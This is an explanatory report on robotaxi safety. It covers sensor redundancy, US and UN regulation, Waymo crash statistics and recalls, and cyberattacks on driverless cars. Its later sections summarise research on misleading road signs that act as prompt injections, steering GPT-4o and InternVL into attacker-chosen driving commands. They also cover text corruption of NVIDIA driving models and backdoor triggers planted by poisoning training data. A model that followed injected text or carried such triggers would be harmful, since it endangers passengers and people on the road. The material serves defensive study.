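Reducing the number of cameras from 29 to 13 may have removed little redundancy. Waymo explains that its new 17-megapixel cameras can cover the surroundings with fewer units than 5- or 8-megapixel cameras, and the car still has lidar and radar as backup. But each camera now matters more, because losing one removes about 8 percent of the cameras, up from 3 percent.

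Tesla has cut sensors further by relying on cameras alone. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told shareholders in July 2026 that the robotaxi service had had "zero notable incidents" in six cities, and that this showed lidar and radar were unnecessary. Without a definition of "notable" or the number of miles driven, the claim is weak evidence about rare failures, which the extra sensors are meant to prevent.

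*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) explored how much hardware an engineer could safely remove from a robotaxi, using a computer model of an invented Level 4 car. The car had 18 parts: eight sensors, four steering and braking actuators, two computers, two networks and two power supplies. The model tested whether the car kept enough ability in every direction, both in normal operation and after a fault, in conditions such as rain, fog and darkness.

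The complete car failed this check in six cases. The worst was judging the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. The original policy required the car to keep driving after camera, lidar and radar failures, and the car passed once the modelers let it make a safe stop instead. Even under the more lenient policies, the rear camera was the only part they could remove by itself, and they could not remove any two parts together.

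Rearranging the parts worked better. The largest saving, 5.55 percent of the car's lifetime cost, came from moving half of the rear lidar's abilities to the front lidar and removing the rear one. The saving stayed positive in all 5,000 sets of cost assumptions that Ferreira and Fallahi tried, although it fell to about 0.7 percent in the least favourable set.

But this design also relied on the car stopping after faults it would otherwise have driven through, and the model left out the cost of towing stranded cars and losing fares. These losses could easily wipe out a saving of 5.55 percent. Ferreira and Fallahi chose the sensor abilities and costs for illustration, and they warn against applying the results to commercial cars. The model does show that a car's hardware needs depend on what it must do after a fault. A company can remove some backups if it accepts more stops, but its passengers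 will spend more time waiting in stopped cars.

### The Cybercab and self-certification

In the US, nobody has to approve a car's design before the maker sells it. The regulator, NHTSA, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and makers certify that their own vehicles comply. NHTSA investigates if a vehicle appears not to meet the standards.

Tesla certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard, and began commercial service in Austin with a small number of the cars on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles and notes that they lack a permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator pedal, steering wheel and mirrors.

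A week later, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). One request concerns the braking standard, which requires a "foot control." The agency also asked whether Tesla attached temporary controls to certify the car. If it did, removing them could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

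Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car without a human driver. The argument is reasonable as engineering, since a pedal that nobody is supposed to press adds little safety, but it is a much less attractive way to regulate cars because it lets each maker decide which safety rules it can ignore. Tesla replied after NHTSA extended the deadline to 30 October, but the public version of its reply is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential. The dispute was still unresolved in early November.

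Tesla could instead have applied for an exemption, but it had not done so when the audit began. Under a procedure called Part 555, a maker may sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not fully meet the standards, if it shows that they are at least as safe overall as vehicles that do. Tesla's Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, enough to use up the allowance in about a week.

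Zoox self-certified its robotaxi in 2022, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*. After a standoff with NHTSA that lasted about two years, it agreed to seek an exemption. It received one in July 2026 and could begin charging for rides.

The exemption process benefits passengers because an applicant has to explain how the whole vehicle achieves its safety and include the test results. A maker that certifies its own car only has to meet the standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and mirrors but don't limit how often the driving software can fail. NHTSA is now rewriting eight of its rules, including those on brake pedals and mirrors. If it finishes before the dispute ends, the missing pedal may stop being a legal problem, and Tesla may never have to show the public what the car does when a steering motor fails.

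### Approval before sale

Under UN and European rules, an authority assesses the driving system before the maker can sell the car. The UN rules approved in June 2026 require audited safety management, credible tests, and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Makers must also monitor how their cars perform on the road and record safety data. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft relied on a safety case, which is the maker's argument that the system is safe, and didn't set a single pass mark. This suits technology that changes quickly, but the result depends on how well the assessors can challenge the maker's argument.

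Even an airliner can be approved for sale with a dangerous flaw. The US aviation regulator certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 with flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, although the plane had two such sensors. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An outside assessor improves the odds of finding such a flaw, but only if the maker discloses enough about the design and the assessor examines it closely.

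The UN forum is ahead of the US on cars without driver controls. Along with the new rules, it amended about 90 older regulations so that they would still work for such cars, UN News reports. The new rules belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China are not parties to that treaty, but they voted to add the same rules to a 1998 treaty, which lets each country decide whether to adopt them and doesn't require countries to recognize each other's approvals.

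Approvals under the 1958 treaty cannot begin before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations is accepting objections until then. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

Since 2022 the EU has had its own approval system for driverless vehicles, which limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the European Commission set out extra requirements so that it could lift the limit for self-parking cars first. The tests include placing the smallest object the car should detect in the middle of its path, behind a curve and on a ramp, and the authority sets the criteria for passing. Starting with parking makes sense because the cars move slowly and can nearly always stop, which is also why a delivery robot needs few backups.

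Delivery robots still have no clear place in the UN system. The new regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UN's expert groups concluded that delivery robots might need their own category, but have left that for later (GlobalAutoRegs, *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

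## How often do driverless cars endanger their passengers, and why?

Waymo has the largest published record of driving with nobody at the controls. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

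Most of the measures count harm to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. The most useful one for a passenger counts crashes in which an airbag went off in the Waymo itself.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag goes off in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Airbag goes off in any vehicle involved | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
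| Anyone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Anyone suffers a serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At these rates, Waymo's cars had roughly 13 crashes that set off their own airbags, where human drivers would have had about 280. Airbags are also a fairer measure than injuries, because Waymo's cars often drive empty between rides, when a bad enough crash would still set off the airbags but injure no passenger.

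Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a wall, are a good test of how well a car drives itself because no other driver is involved. Waymo's cars had 2 that injured someone, compared with the 72 expected from human drivers. They had none that set off an airbag, compared with 54 expected.

The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused an injury, against 169 expected, and they made up almost half of its injury crashes. The published totals do not separate crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which another driver hit the Waymo. Other drivers probably caused many of them, but a car that brakes needlessly can contribute to a crash behind it.

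The 95 percent reduction in serious and fatal injuries is based on very few crashes, about 3 where 58 were expected, so chance could affect the estimate. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 percent, still a large improvement, to 99 percent.

### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo has to report to NHTSA every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and it takes its crash counts from those reports. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then weights the human data toward the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

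Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which, if anything, slightly understates its cars' advantage in those comparisons.

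Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its research partners. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. That is a good answer to the suspicion that the company hides crashes, especially since NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reports. But repeating the calculations does less to settle doubts about the benchmark, because it means using the same comparison drivers that Waymo chose.

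A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million driverless miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so the newness of Waymo's cars seems to explain little of the difference. However, the study covers less than a tenth of Waymo's present mileage, and it is not independent because Waymo took part in it.

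The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right comparison for estimating Waymo's effect on a city's roads. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would rather know how Waymo compares with a sober professional driver. Waymo says no public data on taxis or human ride-hailing would allow this comparison, so its advantage over a good taxi driver could be much smaller than 95 percent.

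Waymo leaves freeways out because it has driven too few miles on them. It includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but doesn't report them separately, since they are too rare for a firm comparison. It also cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but their reliability depends on how accurate the simulator is.

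Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so its statistics miss some dangers to passengers. They would not include a passenger hurt when the car brakes violently for a shadow, or a frightening ride through a closed road if the car hit nothing.

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla has claimed that a car using its driving software is "10x safer" than one driven by a human. In June 2026, two US senators drew on a Reuters investigation to ask NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they object that Tesla compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older.

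The letter also criticises how Tesla decides whether its software was involved. Tesla counts a crash only if the software was on at the moment of impact or in the five seconds before, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver grabbed the wheel ten seconds before a crash because the software had made a mistake, Tesla would not count the crash.

These figures mostly concern Level 2 cars, which have a human driver as the backup, so even if they were perfect, they could not show how safe a Tesla robotaxi is. NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their robotaxis drive, and without the mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. According to the senators, Tesla is also the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crash reports. Outsiders therefore can't check Tesla's assurance that its robotaxis are safe, though none of this is evidence that they are dangerous.

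Zoox has published a good deal about its methods but has driven only about 3 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about three crashes that set off the airbags in their own car. Even if Zoox had none, that would be barely enough to suggest that it does better than human drivers.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

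On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Elliot Slade and his partner were in one of them, about five minutes into a trip on Highway 101, when it reached the construction zone.

Slade told ABC7 Los Angeles that the car first tried to merge into other lanes. It then went through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, and someone shouted "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the construction zone, took an exit and drove into a residential neighbourhood. Slade and his partner feared for their lives, and he worried that the car might hit someone in the road.

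Waymo said in the recall report that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. That fits Slade's account. A car that can't find a gap in merging traffic may treat the cones as the lesser danger, and once past them it has an empty lane ahead. If it doesn't recognise the lane as a construction site, it will treat freeway speed as appropriate. A monitor that checks only for obstacles would have approved the path until a worker or a machine came into view.

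The day after the Bay Area incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars to update their software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the update on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June.

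The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, police were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

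Waymo updated its software that same day so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more Waymos entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to NHTSA recall report 26E086, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere else. On 19 November, it filed the recall, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The cars cannot use freeways for now, while the company works on a permanent remedy. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in any of the closed-lane incidents behind the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*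 (2026).

It is hard to judge how much the June update helped. The spring reports list 13 incidents and the autumn ones 11, but Waymo's fleet grew in between. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether incidents became rarer per mile.

California acted without that number. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesperson said the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, which had evidently not solved the problem. The decision was reasonable, because people work on foot in these zones and a single error at freeway speed could kill several of them as well as the passengers. The department has given no timetable for lifting the restriction, and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

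TNW concluded after the June recall that Waymo's service "was not ready for highway operation", since roadworks are common on American freeways. The autumn incidents support that view and are consistent with the 95 percent figure, which counts only crashes on surface streets.

### Floods, hand signals and oncoming traffic

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car was empty, but the same software was driving passengers elsewhere, and deep water can make a car float or lose its grip. The sensors and perception software worked, but the planning software only slowed the car when it should have stopped it.

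Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As a temporary remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads likely to flood. SFist (2026) reports that in May, after more cars drove into flooded areas, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. Restricting the cars is a sensible stopgap, but it depends on Waymo predicting where roads will flood.

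The second recall of 19 November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The Waymo obeyed the officer at first, but then something temporarily blocked its view. A human driver would usually remember the instruction and wait. Waymo had already updated the software on 6 November so that its cars would respond better to hand signals.

Potter also mentions a rider in Austin who described a Waymo veering into oncoming traffic. That may well be the most dangerous incident for a passenger, but one rider's account can't establish why the car did it.

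The table sorts these cases by the five causes of danger described at the start: broken parts, misjudgment, an attacker, goals the designers set wrongly, and a choice by the car's own AI.

| Case | Passengers aboard | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Two in at least one car | Misjudgment, and perhaps wrongly set priorities |
| Flooded road, 20 April | None | Misjudgment |
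| Officer's hand signals | Unknown | Misjudgment |
| Veering into oncoming traffic | At least one | Unknown |

Most cases of robotaxis stopping on trolley tracks or in traffic also count as misjudgment. The freeway cases are harder to classify. The software misjudged the scene if it failed to recognise a construction zone, but if it recognised the zone and ranked other hazards as worse, its designers had in effect given it the wrong priorities. Waymo's "and/or" leaves both possibilities open, and the company tried to correct both in its update.

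No one has reported a broken part in any of these cases. That is some, but not very strong, evidence that the backup hardware works, because a fault that the backup handled smoothly would rarely make the news.

None of these incidents involved someone interfering with the car's software, sensors or communications. The vandals who attacked an occupied Waymo in San Francisco threatened its passenger directly, without taking over the driving.

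There is also no sign that any of these cars chose to harm its passengers. Misjudgment explains everything Slade's car did, including the acceleration. Seven cars went wrong in the same area on the same day, and a shared weakness in the software is a much simpler explanation for that than seven hostile decisions. From the back seat, Slade's ride would still have felt very much like a choice to harm the passenger, and one headline described the car as having "fled police". The misjudgment explanation comes from Waymo, which has an interest in calling the problem a correctable error, but nothing in Slade's account contradicts it.

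### What a clean record can show

Even if a company's cars have never killed a passenger, the true risk may not be zero. A short calculation gives the highest passenger death rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record.

Suppose that deaths happen independently at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in N miles is then e^(−rN), which is 5 percent when rN is about 3. So if there are no deaths in N miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/N. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one death in that distance would be more than 95 percent.

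The rule is powerful for events that are common among human drivers. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars drove 67.1 million miles without a crash that set off their own airbags, so the upper limit on their rate is 3 in 67.1 million, or about 0.045 per million miles. Human drivers there have 1.00 such crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate is almost certainly at least 20 times lower.

Deaths are far rarer. If no passenger had died in the 271.3 million miles, the upper limit would be 3 in 271.3 million, or about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The US road death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024 and closer to 1.1 in 2025. Having no deaths over that distance would therefore barely rule out a death rate as high as the national average, even if the true rate were far lower.

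The comparison is somewhat less favourable to Waymo than this, because the national rate includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who make up more than a third of the deaths. The rate for people inside vehicles is nearer to 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo would need about 430 million miles without a passenger death to show that its passengers face a lower risk, and it could count only miles with someone on board. If, hypothetically, a third of its miles were driven empty, 271.3 million miles would include only about 181 million with passengers, and the upper limit on its passenger death rate would rise to 1.7 per 100 million miles.

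The US death rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo's because it includes freeways and country roads, where speeds are higher, while Waymo has done most of its driving in cities with little or no snow. A death rate for human drivers on the same streets would be a better comparison. Waymo has published such benchmarks for fatal crashes, but it won't use them until it has driven enough miles.

The 3/N rule also assumes that the future resembles the past. Waymo changes its software often, and it combines miles from many versions because each version alone has too few for firm conclusions. This is common in road-safety research, and the newer versions account for most of the miles. But if only the last 50 million miles used software similar to today's, no deaths over those miles would give an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles.

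Software updates also do not always fix the problem they target. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the updated software had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update. The danger was to children outside the car, but passengers depend on the same process of finding a flaw, changing the software and checking that the change worked.

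Finally, the rule assumes that events happen independently, and software errors often don't. Twelve of the 13 construction-zone incidents in the spring happened on two days, five on one day in Phoenix and seven on another in the Bay Area. A fleet can drive for months without meeting the conditions that expose a flaw, and then many of its cars can meet them at once. Waymo could not have predicted from its Bay Area mileage up to 17 May that seven of its cars there would drive through the cones the next day.

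## Could an attacker turn the car against its passengers?

Researchers have been taking over cars for more than 15 years. An attacker can break into the car's networks or the company's servers, feed misleading input to the sensors or the driving model from outside the car, or tamper with training data or with software updates before they reach the car.

Attacks also undermine the assumption that redundant channels fail independently, because an attacker who can disable one channel can probably disable an identical one at the same time.

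### Breaking in through the network

Many cars send commands to their brakes and steering over a CAN bus. An ordinary CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so any device that can put messages on the bus can imitate another. *How to hack a self-driving car* (Ornes, 2020) recounts how researchers from two American universities exploited this weakness in a demonstration published in 2010. With a laptop connected inside the car, they falsified the fuel gauge, locked the brakes and shut off the engine. Critics and carmakers played down the threat because the researchers had needed to be in the car. A year later, the same team gained access to a car's systems over Bluetooth and cellular connections.

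In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from home while it was driving on a highway. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) reports that they got in through the infotainment system, which runs the in-car entertainment, and interfered with driving functions from there. They scanned for other vehicles with the same weakness and found 2,695 on the road.

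Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, recalled 1.4 million vehicles that July (TIME, *Jeep Cherokee Hack*, 2015). It also blocked remote access to certain vehicle systems at the network level, which required no action from owners (MotorwayAmerica, *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles to install anti-hacking software*, 2015). In September it recalled another 7,810 vehicles and told Fortune (2015) that it knew of no injuries from such attacks.

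The company also stressed that the hack had required "prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle", PBS reported. Miller and Valasek did need a Jeep to study, but once they had written their code, they could use it against cars they had never touched.

Of the intrusions researchers reported in 2025 and 2026, the one into a 2020 Nissan Leaf was probably the most serious for a passenger. The security company PCAutomotive presented it at a conference in 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover*, 2025). The team could track the car, record conversations inside it and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving (Electrek, 2025).

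Other attacks began with a company's servers. In November 2026, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described how they had hijacked customer accounts at two car brands, which let them unlock and start cars remotely. A server still had its default password, according to The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026). The flaw exposed every connected vehicle from both makers until they fixed it (Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers*). The researchers tested the attack only on their own cars and those of consenting owners (Jornal 24 Horas' *Pesquisadores exploram falha para destravar e dar partida em carros à distância*, 2026).

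In 2025, the security company Kaspersky reported a potentially worse flaw. It was in a contractor's web application and could have let attackers take remote control of one maker's entire connected fleet, according to CIO Africa. Kaspersky sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise them, but its finding is consistent with a Swedish study in which more than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars came from outside apps, websites and cloud services (McRae, 2026, *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*).

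An attacker who can unlock or start a car can't necessarily steer it. How much control an intruder gains by breaking into a robotaxi company's servers depends on which commands the cars accept. Tesla lets remote operators drive its cars in rare cases, so a stolen operator account could be more dangerous there than at Waymo, whose staff can move a car only very slowly over a short distance. Waymo's limit protects passengers only if the car itself enforces it, because an intruder could change a limit that exists only on a server.

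An intruder could also do a lot of harm just by making cars stop. The physicist Skanda Vivek simulated an attack that disabled many connected cars at once. If 10 to 20 percent of cars stopped during rush hour, half of Manhattan would come to a standstill. In later simulations, hacking 5 percent of cars gridlocked a five-by-five grid of streets within 15 minutes. Gridlock like this would also trap ambulances and fire engines.

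### Signs that give orders

A conventional sign detector sorts each image into one of a fixed set of categories. It may mistake a stop sign for something else, but a sentence on a billboard can't give it a new instruction. A vision-language-action model is more exposed. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model converts camera images and written instructions into the same kind of internal representation and processes them together. It may therefore treat text in a camera image as an instruction to follow.

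Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL. They searched for signs whose wording and appearance would make a model give an attacker's chosen driving command. They then tried the signs on street images they had not used in the search, and on a small robot car with another robot blocking its path. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's command.

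| Test | Model | No sign | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street images | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| New street images | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17% | 54% |

In one robot test, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still directed the vehicle to proceed because a sign suggested that this was safe.

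The results are alarming for a car that lets such a model drive unchecked, but they apply less to present robotaxis. Neither model was specially trained for driving, and the robot based its decisions on camera images. A car with lidar and an independent collision checker would still detect the obstacle, whatever was written on the sign. Simple signs also failed in some cases. For example, GPT-4o still stopped for pedestrians when someone held up a sign telling it to go.

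Designers can't solve the problem by making the model ignore all text, because a car has to read real road signs. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), the model followed an advertisement's instruction to turn right, although its user had asked it to drive ahead, and drove on despite a real "road closed" sign. The paper proposes a defense that compares the text with everything else in view. In a drone test, this defense rejected a misleading message about a landing site because there were people on the site.

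Some attacks on sensors involve no text. Ornes describes an experiment in which false GPS signals stopped an autonomous vehicle by making it appear to have reached its destination. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists an attack, tested in simulation and on a real robot, that fed false sensor signals to vision-language-action models.

### Garbled instructions

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted only the text given to two NVIDIA driving models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, and left the camera images unchanged. Both models write an explanation before they plan a path. The researchers changed capital letters, scrambled words or altered characters, but kept the meaning. They assumed an attacker who could send text to the models and read their output but could not see inside them.

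In one test, they tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each of 195 recorded scenes, and counted the attack on a scene as a success if any version worked. In the other, the models drove through 50 simulated scenes with one random corruption per decision, and each decision affected what happened next.

| Result | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation changed, recorded scenes | 84% | 42% |
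| Path got worse, recorded scenes | 34% | 12% |
| Path got worse, simulated driving | 72% | 48% |

Corrupted explanations did not reliably lead to unsafe driving. In the recorded scenes where the explanation changed, Alpamayo 1's collision rate was slightly lower than with clean text, and Alpamayo 1.5's stayed the same. In the scenes where the path got worse, the collision rate rose from about 10 to 16 percent for Alpamayo 1 and from zero to 11 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. The garbled text seems to have affected the driving partly through something other than the written explanation. This fits Yu, Feng and Elbaum's finding that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations often do not match its paths.

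In the simulator, successful attacks caused about three or four additional collisions for Alpamayo 1, far fewer than one would expect from the 72 percent figure, because many of the changed paths were worse but did not lead to a collision. Some simulated drives were also unsafe even without the corruption, and the corruption occasionally removed one kind of failure while causing another.

ReasonBreak is better evidence that the models are fragile than that an attacker could steer them. An attacker who scrambles letters in an instruction can make the driving worse but can't choose where the car goes. When the researchers gave the models clear but malicious instructions, the models mostly ignored them. The fragility matters even without an attacker, though, because speech recognition could garble a passenger's request.

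Software that corrected spelling, case and spacing before the text reached Alpamayo 1 cut the attacks' success rate against the model's explanations from 84 to 43 percent. Teymoorianfard and colleagues warn that this simple defense would not stop attackers who adapt to it, or attacks through images.

### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a cue that makes a model misbehave in a way somebody trained into it. Without the cue, the model behaves normally. An attacker plants one by slipping examples into the training data that pair the cue with the behaviour they want. Li and colleagues point out that developers often train these models on recordings from many sources, some of which may not have been vetted.

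*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes planting a trigger in a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop. The researchers altered roughly 1,400 of its 28,130 training clips (5 percent). In each altered clip, a delivery rider in yellow approached the car in the first four frames and was missing from the next four. The model learned to predict that such a rider would vanish.

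When the rider appeared in test clips, the model predicted a clear road 92.5 percent of the time. A separate planning model, trained only on clean data, relied on that prediction and chose to keep going in 90.3 percent of cases where it should have slowed or stopped. Both errors occurred together in 86.2 percent of cases. When no such rider was present, the first model performed about as well as before.

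The trigger can be much less conspicuous than a yellow rider. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined graffiti on walls with a change in the language of the instruction. With 10 percent of the training data poisoned, their attack worked 90 percent of the time and never activated by mistake. The model's scores on ordinary tasks improved, but they partly measured how closely its written answers matched reference answers, which is not a measure of safe driving. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger was a particular pattern of movement by nearby cars, which made the poisoned car turn left suddenly.

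Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger appears in one of every 10 million scenes, and a company replays a million scenes before each release. Each round of testing would have about a 10 percent chance of including the trigger.

The danger grows when a company sends the poisoned model to its whole fleet. Waymo's June 2026 recall corrected the software in 3,871 cars, and a bad update could reach just as many. Companies can reduce this risk by testing an update on a few cars first. This works well for a defect that shows up every day, but one that appears only when someone triggers it could go unnoticed in the trial and be in every car by the time that happens.

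So far, researchers have planted these triggers in research models and mostly tested them on recorded or simulated driving. A robotaxi company that collects its own data and controls who can change it is much harder to attack than a developer who downloads a model from the internet.

### Keeping an attacker away from the controls

The main lesson of the Jeep case is to separate the entertainment network from the driving network. A gateway, a small computer between the two, can block any message that isn't on an approved list. A robotaxi can't cut the connection completely because passengers use the screen to ask it to pull over. The gateway should pass that request and block anything resembling a steering command. Critical messages can also carry a cryptographic code, so the brakes reject commands from any device without the right key.

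The keys must differ between cars. Researchers at UC San Diego found that every alarm in one dealer-installed line used the same key, so cracking it gave access to every car with one of those alarms. *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than two million vehicles have a vulnerable dealer-installed system. The alarm could stop a parked car from starting but could not shut down a running one. Its maker released a fix in July 2026.

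Digital signatures protect software updates. The company signs each update with a secret key, and the car installs it only if the signature is valid. If someone changes even one character of the update before it reaches the car, the check fails. But a valid signature proves only that the file was signed with the company's key, so it gives no protection if an attacker steals the key or if the company unknowingly signs a model that contains a hidden trigger.

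Overlapping sensor types make a car harder to deceive. A misleading sign may fool a camera-based model, but it doesn't change the distance that lidar measures to a wall. If GPS suddenly places the car two streets away, the wheel sensors and the map can show that the position is wrong. A car that relies mainly on cameras has fewer such checks.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in countries that apply it, including those of the EU. A maker must show an approval authority that it manages cyber risks from design through use on the road, and must report on its monitoring at least once a year. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. The US does not apply either regulation.

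Under ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, engineers list what an attacker might target, trace the possible routes to it, and rate each route by how feasible the attack is and how much harm it could do. These ratings are much less certain than the failure rates in ISO 26262. A steering motor's failure rate stays fairly stable, but an attack that looks infeasible today may become easy when someone publishes a new technique. *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?* (McManus, 2026) reports that most security engineers in the British car industry expect vehicles to become more vulnerable within three years.

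### Which failsafes would still work?

Most of a driverless car's failsafes protect against some attacks and not others.

| Failsafe | Helps if | Does not help if |
|---|---|---|
| Second steering or brake channel | The attacker disables one channel | Both channels accept the same harmful command |
| Second computer | The attack crashes only one | Both have the same software flaw |
| Independent collision checker | The attacker controls only the main driving system | The attacker can bypass or reprogram the checker |
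| Automatic stop | The car detects the attack and can still steer and brake | The attacker wants the car to stop |
| Remote staff | Their connection is still secure | The attacker has blocked or taken over the connection |
| Stop button wired to a separate brake controller | The attacker controls the driving software | The attacker also controls the brake controller |

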